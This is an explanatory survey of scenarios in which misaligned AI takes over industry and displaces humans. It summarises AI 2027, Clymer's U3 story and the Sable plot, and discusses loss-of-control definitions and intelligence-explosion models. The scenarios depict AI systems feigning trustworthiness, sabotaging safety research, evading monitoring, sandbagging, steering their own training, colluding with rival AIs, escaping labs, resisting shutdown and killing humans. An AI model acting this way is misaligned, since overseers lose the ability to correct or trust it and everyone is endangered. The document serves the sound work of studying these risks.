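# How an AI could take control of industry and push humans out of the economy: the scenarios and their critics

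## What an AI takeover of the economy means, and the terms needed to follow it

An AI takeover of the economy is a hypothetical scenario in which an artificial intelligence gains control of production (mines, power stations, factories, transport), uses it mainly to build more productive capacity, and leaves humans with no economic power and no way to regain it. The literature on the idea consists of written scenarios, some told month by month, and related models and objections.

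Most step-by-step scenarios follow roughly the same order. AI systems speed up AI research inside one company. The company, and later its government, trusts the resulting systems with more than anyone can check. The systems then receive authority over industry, and sometimes over weapons, and direct the building of robots and factories that can build more of both. The end point is a *robot economy*, meaning mines, power plants, factories and machines that run and reproduce themselves without human labour. Human work earns little in such an economy, and strikes have no force, because the machines don't depend on human labour for anything they need. Compounding growth makes the change hard to undo. An industrial base that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years, so a machine sector that people could once have switched off becomes larger than the rest of the economy.

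### The basic terms

Trouble in these scenarios usually starts with *misalignment*, which means that an AI pursues aims different from those its developers intended. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes a harmless case. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal from its training, a fault known as *goal misgeneralisation*. In *goal misspecification*, developers set a target that doesn't accurately capture what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators but no better at giving correct answers. Words like "aim" and "deception" describe behaviour here. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant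 capabilities by observable outputs and assume nothing about whether a system has experiences.

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off important AI systems. For example, a grid operator that could not disconnect its control software without blacking out the country would have lost control of it. Misalignment alone does not cause loss of control, because good enough safeguards might keep even a misaligned system under control, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Bengio and colleagues name three requirements: the system has the capabilities to undermine control, it tends to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity.

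Official definitions of "loss of control" differ in how strict they are. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, covers humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues require that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A developer that could not shut down one runaway program for a weekend would meet the EU definition but fall well short of the stricter one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both cases in which people passively cede control and cases in which AI systems actively undermine it. The economic scenarios generally depend on both, with people willingly handing over industry and AI systems then refusing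 to give it back.

An *AI takeover* is a loss of control in which AI systems hold decisive power over the world's resources and humans cannot win it back. For example, AI systems might run and defend the ports, power plants and arms factories, and no army or parliament could remove them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the usual reason for expecting an attempt, which is that AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests may prefer a world they fully control.

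*AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost. An employer could give it an accountant's or a logistics planner's job and pay no more than the salary. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can depend on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, lists eight definitions in current use. It also cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Superintelligence* is an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. A single system would surpass the best chip designers at chip design and the best general staff at planning a military campaign.

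*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It is fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years. A laboratory that had AGI in January and superintelligence by August would have gone through a fast takeoff. Authors use different scales, though. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses "fast" only for minutes to a couple of weeks, and on that scale seven months is slow. Speed matters because it might give the leader a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor, which might be a state, a company or an AI, to get its way against all the others together. A state able to disarm every rival in an afternoon would have one.

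### Redundancy, loss of political control, and death

Writers on this subject often conflate three outcomes, though each can happen without the next: humans become economically unnecessary, humans lose political control, and humans die.

People are economically unnecessary when production would continue without their labour. Economists disagree about whether AI will bring this about. Bengio and colleagues report that some expect modest effects, while others argue that wages and employment would fall significantly if AI surpassed humans at nearly all tasks. Even the second view is about labour markets and doesn't settle who would govern. Pensioners, for example, vote without doing paid work. A population that owned the machines, or could tax whoever did, might live off their output and keep its courts, its elections and control of its army. It is harder to say how long people could keep those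 institutions once nobody needed their work, and much of the dispute over *gradual disempowerment*, the step-by-step loss of human influence with no sudden seizure of power, is about that question.

A permanent loss of political control doesn't have to kill anyone either. People might live long, comfortable lives under arrangements they had no power to change. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), irreversible loss of control over some systems "is not necessarily catastrophic". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) predicts worse outcomes, ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, locked in indefinitely, but also distinguishes them from extinction.

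The order is not fixed either. A war fought with automated weapons could kill people whose labour was still needed, and a government could lose command of an automated army while most of its citizens had jobs. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance where AI selects what people read and so erodes their understanding of the world they are trying to steer. An argument that AI will push wages towards zero therefore does not establish that AI will take over, and is even further from establishing that humans will go extinct.

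### A short history of the idea

Samuel Butler imagined machines as rivals to humanity in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Alan Turing later cited when he wrote about machines taking control. The modern argument dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Good reasons, in a passage reproduced in Chalmers's *The Singularity*, that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom based his book *Superintelligence* (2014) on this loop. Brundage's (2015) review describes the book's three parts, which cover the paths to superintelligence, its dangers, and strategies for dealing with it. People came to picture a single system that improves itself in one place and then overpowers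 an unprepared world.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought that image was probably wrong. His essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes AI already spread through companies, police forces and ministries, with people "getting richer for a while" as their control over events weakens. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, the best known of several detailed narratives that again describe a rapid takeover centred on one laboratory. In the same period, other researchers developed accounts of gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of those gradual accounts, credits them with explicitly adding the economic, cultural, political, military and legal domains to the analysis.

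### How takeover scenarios differ

Most of these scenarios differ in how fast AI capabilities increase, whether one AI system takes over or many do, and what is wrong with the systems' goals. Researchers usually divide problems with goals into outer misalignment, where the training target itself is wrong, and inner misalignment, where the system acquires some other goal during training.

Readers of Bostrom's book came away picturing a fast takeover by one system. Either kind of misalignment could lead to this, since a system able to defeat everyone would be about as dangerous with a badly chosen goal as with an accidental one. Christiano's essay describes a slow takeover by many systems. Its first half describes outer misalignment, in which institutions optimise what they can measure, such as reported crimes, and drift away from what people wanted, such as fewer crimes. Its second half describes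 inner misalignment, in which some systems come to seek influence for its own sake and behave well for as long as that serves their aim. *Production Web*, a scenario by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, also describes a slow takeover by many systems, which are trained to pursue something as crude as maximum output.

A fast takeoff tends to go with a single dominant AI, and a slow one with many competing systems. Christiano concedes that with a fast enough takeoff his own expectations "start to look more like the caricature", because AI would have no time to spread before the trouble began, and the same problems would occur inside one laboratory. But a slow takeoff can also end with a single winner. In an earlier scenario of Kokotajlo's, AI spreads gradually through the economy until one system buys more computing hardware than its rivals, uses it to improve itself and gets far ahead of them.

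Fast and slow scenarios rest on different assumptions, so critics need different arguments against them. In a fast scenario, the AI starts with almost nothing and has to beat everybody, so it must be enormously capable, but people need to make very few mistakes beyond deciding to build it. In a slow scenario, the AI already runs factories and logistics, so it can succeed with much less capability. The writer must instead explain why companies and governments keep deploying such systems for years despite visible accidents, and the explanation is nearly always competitive pressure. To rebut the slow scenarios, a critic has to argue that people would heed the warnings, because showing that a fast takeoff is unlikely doesn't make the slow ones less plausible.

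### When people use AI to seize power

Suppose a small group, such as the leaders of a company or an army, used obedient AI systems to take over industry and government. Everyone else might end up as powerless as in an AI takeover, and the group would need workers just as little. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside *anyone's* control, so this scenario would not qualify, because someone could still call off the takeover.

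This kind of coup requires something close to the opposite of misalignment, because the plotters need AI systems that reliably do what they intend. Better alignment research reduces the risk of an AI takeover but could, if nothing else changed, make such a coup easier. Limiting who may command powerful systems and requiring several parties to agree would address the risk of a coup more directly. The think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) warns that power may concentrate among model developers, chip suppliers and data-centre owners. CFG's *The future of AI* includes a scenario in which a few firms control AI so completely that governments cannot challenge them.

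Other classifications make the same distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates misuse by humans, misalignment, and systemic risks that arise even though no single system behaves badly. Critch (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sorts extinction scenarios by whether the killing was intended and, if so, whether by states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. Some scenarios fit more than one category. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that someone might deliberately release a highly autonomous system. A group could also stage a coup using AI systems that turn out to have aims of their own.

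### Scenario, forecast and threat model

A *scenario* is a connected story of how events could unfold, written to work out consequences. A *forecast* attaches a date or a probability to an event, ideally one defined precisely enough to check later. A *threat model* is an explicit account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and under which conditions. For example, a story in which robot factories cover a desert by 2031 is a scenario, and "a 15 percent chance of a million humanoid robots at work by 2031" is a forecast. A threat model would set out what a misaligned system would need to misuse the factories, such as authority to place orders and the absence of an independent audit.

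Confusing the three leads to bad criticism and bad defence. Christiano wrote of his own subject that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". For example, if a story has six steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the previous one has, the whole story has about a 26 percent chance. Every added detail makes the story less likely. But the general outcome can be more likely than any one story about it, because other routes may lead to it. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments treat AI forecasts as defence planners treat contingencies, by picking futures that are plausible, consequential and demanding, and preparing for them without waiting for agreement on the odds. CFG likewise chose its five scenarios, including one in which AI progress stalls, to stress-test policies.

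Forecasts can also be confusing because people use the same name for different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products and workflows, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. A takeover of the economy requires all three stages, or an AI that can compress them.

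A threat model is the easiest of the three to argue with, because a critic can challenge one step at a time. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* lists six conditions for rapid catastrophe and reduces disagreement about fast takeoff to which condition is implausible. It also concludes that a takeover that depends on new physical technology cannot be fast, however intelligent the system is, because testing is slow. This conclusion applies directly to factories. Few threat models are this detailed, and Bengio and colleagues list the shortage among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control.

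Uuk and colleagues took eight properties from existing threat models, among them strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and graded 19 experimental studies of them. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely loss of control is. The main weakness was realism, since no study showed convincingly that its results would carry over from the test setting to real use. The studies tested systems from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rating is of little use for judging the more capable systems that have followed.

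## Three written accounts of a takeover that starts in one laboratory

Three stories from 2025 describe an AI takeover that begins inside a single company. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025), by an AI safety researcher, came out in February. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which spends three chapters on the story of an AI named Sable. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence.

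In each story the company's newest AI is misaligned, people ignore or miss the warnings, and few or no humans survive. The stories differ mainly in how the AI gets control of industry. In *AI 2027* people willingly hand over control about two years before the AI attacks anyone. In the other two stories the AI slips out of its developer's control early, works covertly, and attacks while people still run most of the economy.

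### A vote to keep Agent-4 running

*AI 2027* follows the fictional American company OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind it. OpenBrain mainly wants its AI systems to speed up AI research, and it keeps the best ones for its own use. Each generation, from Agent-1 to Agent-5, helps build the next. In February 2027 China steals the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained system. By the autumn the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind, and fear of losing that lead influences nearly every later American decision.

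Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. Only a small part of the training dealt with honesty, and that part could not distinguish honest answers from answers that merely looked honest, except on a narrow range of checkable questions. Agent-4 ends up with drives to continue AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown, and with almost no concern for what humans want. The story compares it to a chief executive who wants profit and obeys regulations only as far as necessary. Agent-4 does not try to escape, because it has more to gain by seeming trustworthy. If OpenBrain continues to trust it, Agent-4 will get to design Agent-5.

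OpenBrain's safety researchers then find inconclusive evidence that Agent-4 is secretly sabotaging their work. They want to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a weaker but more transparent successor. Agent-4 already runs much of the company's daily business, including its cybersecurity. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company executives and government officials.

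The researchers tell the committee that Agent-4 may be misaligned, that the whole project now depends on it, and that trusting it further could lead to a takeover. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would lose the American lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project or negotiate a last-minute treaty. As a compromise, the chief executive proposes continuing at almost full speed with more safety training and closer monitoring. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The extra training removes the warning signs but doesn't change Agent-4's aims.

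The story's second ending, "slowdown", branches off at this vote. OpenBrain goes back to a less capable system and adopts a design that lets people read the AI's reasoning. It eventually builds a superintelligence that does what the committee wants. *AI 2027*'s short summary of this ending says the arrangement gives a few executives and officials power over humanity's fate, and that they happen to use it mostly well. So even the hopeful ending leaves a small group able to stage the kind of coup that depends on obedient AI.

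In the "race" ending, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027 and runs 400,000 copies. Older systems are supposed to monitor it, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are not capable enough to understand what it does, and Agent-4 is on its side. Agent-5 shows the committee that with more freedom it could improve power plants and data centres, develop very profitable products, lobby for OpenBrain in Washington and help the military win the arms race. The committee gives it more autonomy in all these areas. China's leader, who fears both an American victory and a misaligned AI, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders persuade the President to refuse.

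By December the most powerful members of Congress, Cabinet officials and military leaders are consulting Agent-5 for hours every day. It quietly slants its advice and trades favours to gain influence. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately give it no supernatural power of persuasion. They write that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because it tells important people something they already want to believe. Agent-5 might already be able to stage a coup, but it waits because people could probably still switch it off.

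According to the story, this was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control of their future. No robot factory has opened yet, so people lose control before the transfer of industry in 2028. They agree to that transfer on the advice of the system they would have needed to restrain, and it makes their loss of control permanent.

### The robot economy of 2028 to 2030

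By the middle of 2028 Agent-5 is far more intelligent than any human in every field and controls all of OpenBrain's computing power. It still needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always accept its recommendations. OpenBrain releases it to the public. Many people lose their jobs, but most are happy to be replaced because tax revenue grows very quickly and politicians, acting on Agent-5's advice, are generous with it.

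Governments build up industry because they fear each other. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is developing terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. The two systems have already agreed to support each other's interests against humans. Both countries create special economic zones, where the government waives ordinary regulations and AI acts as the central planner.

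At first, people supply nearly everything the zones need. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI move in for very high pay and build the factories, while Agent-5 directs every detail of their work through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses.

*AI 2027* compares the process to car factories switching to planes and tanks in the Second World War. In the zones, existing factories switch to making robots. The robots help build better factories, which make more advanced robots, and the cycle repeats. Some of the output is consumer goods and weapons, but most is more manufacturing capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. If they were cut off from the rest of the world, their economy would double in about a year, compared with about twenty years for the present world economy. Trade with the human economy makes the doubling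 time shorter still. *AI 2027* bases the one-year estimate partly on modern car factories, which produce roughly their own weight in cars in less than a year.

In 2029 the United States and China agree to end their arms race. Their AI systems propose the central part of the deal, which is to replace both systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, meant to help both countries flourish. Under international monitoring, the United States replaces all the chips that ran Agent-5. The deal is actually a compromise between the two misaligned systems, though people see it as a triumph of diplomacy. Consensus-1 inherits the aims of both systems and has no rival left.

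By late 2029 the zones are crowded with robots and factories, and governments worldwide allow new ones. Humans realise they are obsolete. A few niche industries still sell to the robot economy. Everyone else either goes through the motions of a job or lives on a luxurious universal basic income, paid to every person whether they work or not. Medicine can cure most diseases, and poverty has ended. People know that the AI could overpower them, but they trust it more with every week that passes without an attack. Humans have lost political control by this stage, but the AI has not killed anyone.

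By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, leaving only the places where people live. Consensus-1 gets permission to expand there. It builds around people for about three months, then kills them all in a biological attack because they are in the way. Its robots store scans of the victims' brains for possible study or revival. By 2035 its industry has spread through the solar system. On Earth, bioengineered creatures that resemble humans sit in imitation offices and approve of everything the machines do.

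Consensus-1 waits a long time before attacking because it wants to be sure of winning, and its chances improve as it gains power. It attacks only when humans can no longer stop it. People therefore can't tell from a quiet period whether they are safe, since an aligned AI and a patient misaligned one would behave the same way.

### Hidden factories in Clymer's story

Clymer's story starts in early 2025 and covers about two years. Early AI systems learn to operate computers, and a company uses loops of self-improvement to train a much more powerful successor, U3. As in *AI 2027*, the new system takes over research inside the company and hides its real aims by acting cooperative. Some people worry that U3 may be misaligned and that nobody can understand its internal reasoning, but the company largely ignores them because commercial and geopolitical competition is so intense.

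The two plots diverge once U3 becomes superintelligent, because U3 doesn't wait for anyone to give it authority. It secretly takes over its developer's systems and spreads to computers around the world, including those of rival countries. It then causes a war between major powers and releases engineered diseases, and human society collapses.

U3 secretly prepares industrial bases before the collapse, using human recruits as well as machines. Afterwards it outpaces what remains of the world's governments and takes control. This plan needs much less industry than the one in *AI 2027* because U3 only has to outproduce what survives the collapse. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy grows inside a functioning world economy until it surpasses the rest of it.

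However, the plan depends much more on secrecy. An industrial base needs electricity, materials and deliveries, all of which leave traces, and U3 must keep any suppliers, grid operators or intelligence agencies who might see those traces from working out what they mean. A skeptic could accept everything the story assumes about U3's intelligence and still question whether anyone could hide so much construction. The war and the epidemic reduce this problem but don't remove it, because U3 has to prepare the bases before either begins.

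U3 confines the few surviving humans to managed environments. They have no economic value or political power, and they stay alive only because U3 allows it.

### How Sable gets a workforce

Sable starts with far less than Agent-5 or U3 has when taking control. SuperSummary's study guide to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the plot in detail. The fictional company Galvanic has just finished training Sable, a reasoning system with a humanlike long-term memory. Sable thinks in vectors (long lists of numbers) rather than words, and it performs better the more machines it runs on.

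Galvanic tests Sable by running it for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that most AI systems run on, and giving it difficult mathematical problems. AI in Context, a video channel that adapted the story, quotes the book's estimate in its notes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable produces more than a trillion vectors that night. If each were worth one English word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think them all.

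Sable spends much of the night improving how it thinks, and its thinking changes so much that Galvanic's monitoring no longer detects signs of danger. One of the problems is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open when the book came out. Sable could prove it but decides not to, because a proof would attract too much attention. It then manipulates its further training so that later copies will follow its plan.

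A few days later, Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers. Its copies begin to coordinate, and they use theft and deception to set up an independent copy that Galvanic can't monitor. This copy runs on 2,000 GPUs, a hundredth of the number in the test. Sable also secretly replaces Sable-mini, the smaller version that Galvanic is about to release to the public, and so gains influence over people everywhere.

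Over the next two months, the AI accumulates money, contacts and favours, partly through legitimate remote work. It also promotes robotics research, and a human intermediary keeps some advanced robots for it in a remote barn. But it has hardly any industry of its own and still depends on people to keep the electricity on and the chip factories open.

About five months after its release, Sable's main concern is that someone else will build a competing AI. It sabotages rival developers, but it can't reach certain military laboratories whose networks have no outside connection. It therefore causes a worldwide epidemic to weaken human control without destroying the infrastructure it needs.

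The epidemic gives Sable its workforce. The authorities arrest a researcher, and people turn to AI for help. Every GPU in the world is switched to running Sable-mini, which designs a separate treatment for each patient. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, and so many jobs are vacant that nobody opposes automation anymore. A year later, the disease is returning in treated patients, and factories are making humanoid robots to replace the growing number of dead workers.

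In a sense, people agree to this. If a tenth of the workforce had died and robots were available, most governments would want to use the robots. But the people who decide don't know that the AI they rely on created the labor shortage. Sable also needs far less political skill than Agent-5 to take over industry, because by this stage it doesn't have to persuade anyone.

Sable becomes superintelligent only after three years. It had tried to improve itself earlier but ran into the same problem as its makers, since ordinary training would have changed its goals and it couldn't yet redesign itself by hand. Eventually it understands its own workings completely, writes a better version of itself, and repeats the process. By then it has already taken over much of the world's labour, whereas in *AI 2027* superintelligence comes first and robot factories follow. The prospect of a slow takeoff is therefore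 not enough reason to reject Sable's story.

After that, Sable no longer needs human technology. In about a week it develops factories the size of molecules, which build copies of themselves from elements common in the air. Their number may double as often as once an hour, and at that rate one factory would become almost 17 million in a day. Sable designs fusion reactors to power the factories, and the main limit on growth becomes how quickly the planet can get rid of heat.

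Sable probably kills the remaining humans deliberately, though Yudkowsky and Soares think its industry might also kill them as a side effect. Sable turns the Earth and the other solid planets into computers, factories and interstellar probes. Yudkowsky and Soares call the particular technologies speculative in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, an answer on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It. They are more confident that a superintelligence would get close to the limits of what the laws of physics allow.

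The plot doesn't depend on Sable's unusual design. AI in Context's version of Sable is more like today's language models, in that it reasons in text and runs as many separate copies. The channel made these changes partly for simplicity, but it also concluded that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to create the same danger.

### Permission and secrecy

In *AI 2027*, people give permission for almost every step. The committee keeps Agent-4 and gives Agent-5 more autonomy, the military takes humans out of the loop, governments open the zones, and investors pay for them. According to the story's summary, persuading people to use the AI more widely is not difficult, because "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways". Agent-5 lies often, but most of its lies strengthen reasons people already have, such as fear of China.

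U3 and Sable lie for a different purpose, to avoid most situations in which anyone could refuse them. Once an independent copy is running, no committee votes on it and no President could accept a treaty. People still help both systems as recruits, customers or patients, but hardly any understand what they are helping with.

This affects which safeguards could work. In *AI 2027*, people could have prevented the takeover by deciding differently. Two more votes would have given the committee a majority for stopping, and the President could have accepted the Chinese offer. To stop Sable, people would have to act before it left the laboratory or find it very soon afterwards. Independent audits and limits on what AI may control would help most against Agent-5, while security and monitoring inside the company would matter more against Sable and U3.

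The same difference affects how convincing the stories are. *AI 2027* needs governments, armies and investors in two rival countries to hand over power within about a year, and it has to explain why nobody who could stop this does. The covert stories don't need this cooperation, but they require an AI to deceive its developers, its customers and several governments for months without a serious mistake.

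They also need a careless company. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this is "one of the weakest points in the story". Galvanic could have connected fewer GPUs, or shut Sable down when the first warnings appeared. They still think the carelessness is realistic, and expect real companies to make more mistakes, and more foolish ones. They place the point of no return when Galvanic continues despite the warnings, before Sable owns any machines. In *AI 2027* the point of no return also comes before the robots, but people have several more chances to stop.

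### What the authors claim to predict

Kokotajlo and colleagues state that their goal in *AI 2027* is "predictive accuracy", though they also call the task impossible and describe their story as one of many possible futures. *AI 2027* relies on existing trends up to the end of 2026, and they consider everything after that much less certain. They think AI progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. They compare predicting what happens after AI systems surpass humans to guessing the moves of a much better chess player.

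The title has also caused misunderstandings. When they published, the authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later, so they thought AGI was at least as likely to arrive after 2027 as by then. In July 2025 they pushed back their median forecast for an AI that could outperform the best human programmers by another year and a half. They don't recommend either ending. They prefer the decision to slow down, but they don't endorse many of the other choices in that branch.

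Clymer says in the title only that a takeover "might" happen in two years. He presents the story in its preface as a worst nightmare, not a prediction, and he did not expect AI to progress that quickly.

According to SuperSummary, Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes Sable's methods, Galvanic's precautions and the timing as illustrations. Its only real prediction is that humanity would have no chance against a superintelligence if companies and countries keep racing to build one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to playing against Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even though nobody can predict its moves.

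*Why did you pick this setup?*, another answer on the If Anyone Builds It site, says the story is set close to the present mainly because that was easier to write. It calls this setting "more plausible, and thus less realistic", because the real future will probably be stranger than readers would accept in fiction. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* adds that the especially slow course of events was also a choice. Sable could have become superintelligent in its first night, and the book could have skipped the middle chapter.

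The prediction about the ending is hard to test against the story. A plot with many steps is unlikely to come true exactly, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nearly every other plot would end the same way. In one alternative they list, there is no breakthrough, and AI spreads slowly through the economy until, one ordinary day, AI systems acting together could push humans aside if they tried. This resembles the slow takeover Christiano described in 2019 more than it resembles the Sable story.

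However, one story can't show that all the others would end the same way. The authors acknowledge that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing, and that the arguments in the first part of the book "are what ultimately carry the case". A reader who finds Sable believable has reason to think that such a takeover is possible, but would need those arguments to conclude that it is nearly certain.

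### The three plots compared

| | *AI 2027*, race ending | Clymer's U3 | Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 after a 6–4 vote in October 2027 | A company trains U3 through self-improvement and disregards the warnings | Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 GPUs |
| Time taken | Under three years, to mid-2030 | About two years, from early 2025 | About three years to superintelligence, then extinction |
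| Source of authority | The committee, the President, the military and the laws of the economic zones | None; U3 takes control covertly | None at first; later, people's dependence on AI during the epidemic |
| When industry changes hands | 2028, about two years before the attack | U3 prepares secret bases before the attack and becomes dominant after it | After the epidemic begins, about two years into the story |
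| Need for human cooperation | High until the robot economy can run itself: permits, money and labour | Low, apart from recruits | Moderate: people maintain the infrastructure until robots replace them, without knowing Sable's aims |
| Fate of humans | All die; the AI stores scans of their brains | Most die; the AI confines a few survivors | All die |

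## How quickly AI research could speed up inside one laboratory

In *AI 2027* and in Clymer's story, one company gets far ahead because AI systems do its AI research. Each system helps build a better one, which then takes over more of the work. If this process is fast enough, the company could gain a lead that nobody can match.

A small lead matters more when research moves faster. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain in August 2027. AI has made OpenBrain's research 25 times faster, so in two months OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much as it would in about four years without AI. DeepCent's AI makes its research only 10 times faster, so DeepCent keeps falling further behind.

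If OpenBrain runs out of improvements to discover, its research will slow down and its rivals can catch up. A takeover that starts in one laboratory therefore requires research there to become much faster and stay fast long enough.

### The progress multiplier

The *progress multiplier* is how many times faster AI research moves with AI help than without it. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time spent running experiments.

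The multiplier counts only better algorithms. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and the other half to increases in computing power, which continue at their normal rate in the story. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall AI progress only about five times faster.

The multiplier also doesn't measure how far research can go. Suppose that with ordinary human research, the cost of training a system like GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, halves every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days. But *AI 2027* suggests that the cost might halve only five to ten times before researchers ran into diminishing returns and physical limits. The rapid progress would then end after 18 to 37 days.

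In the story, OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 1.5 to 50 in less than two years:

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

### When faster research leads to even faster research

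Replacing human researchers with AI would speed up research once. For research to keep accelerating on the same chips, each improvement must make the next one come sooner. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) reduces this to the question of how much better AI software gets when research effort doubles.

Let *E* be all the research effort that has gone into AI software so far. Let *S* be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much work AI systems can do on a fixed number of chips. If *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort, then

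*S* ∝ *E*^*r*

Progress accelerates if *r* is greater than 1 and slows if *r* is less than 1. If *r* equals 1, efficiency keeps doubling at a constant rate.

The threshold is 1 because each doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the one before. If efficiency more than doubles during one doubling of effort, AI systems on the same chips can complete the next in less time. If AI does all the research and the first doubling of effort takes three months, the next three take about 2.6, 2.3 and 2 months with *r* = 1.2, or about 4.5, 7 and 10.5 months with *r* = 0.4.

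Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for *r*, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so progress could either accelerate rapidly or fade rapidly. They think there is about a 50 percent chance that software improvements alone could keep progress accelerating, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

Training time also limits the speed of the loop. A company needs about three months to train a new leading model, although it can fine-tune an existing one much faster. Davidson and colleagues think acceleration is more likely if AI also designs better chips (75 percent), and even more likely if robots also build the chip factories (90 percent). But those loops are slower, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

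Even if the feedback loop eventually fades, it could have large effects first. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites a 2025 estimate by Davidson that the loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one year, and might compress as many as ten. In recent years, the number of AI systems that a given set of chips can run has more than tripled annually. At that rate, a company that made three years of progress in one could go from 10 million digital workers to about 270 million in that year.

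### Why 300,000 copies speed up research only 50 times

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times faster than a human, do as much thinking as 15 million people. That is about 5,000 times the labour of a company with 3,000 human employees. Yet OpenBrain's algorithms improve only about 50 times faster than they would without AI.

Experiments need computing power. Testing a new training method means training a model with it, which takes the same number of chips for the same time whether a human or an AI had the idea. If all the chips are in use, adding researchers only makes the queue longer. Better researchers can pick more promising experiments and learn more from each one, but the number of chips still limits how many experiments they can run.

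Earlier in the scenario, in March 2027, the copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times normal speed, but they make research only four times faster.

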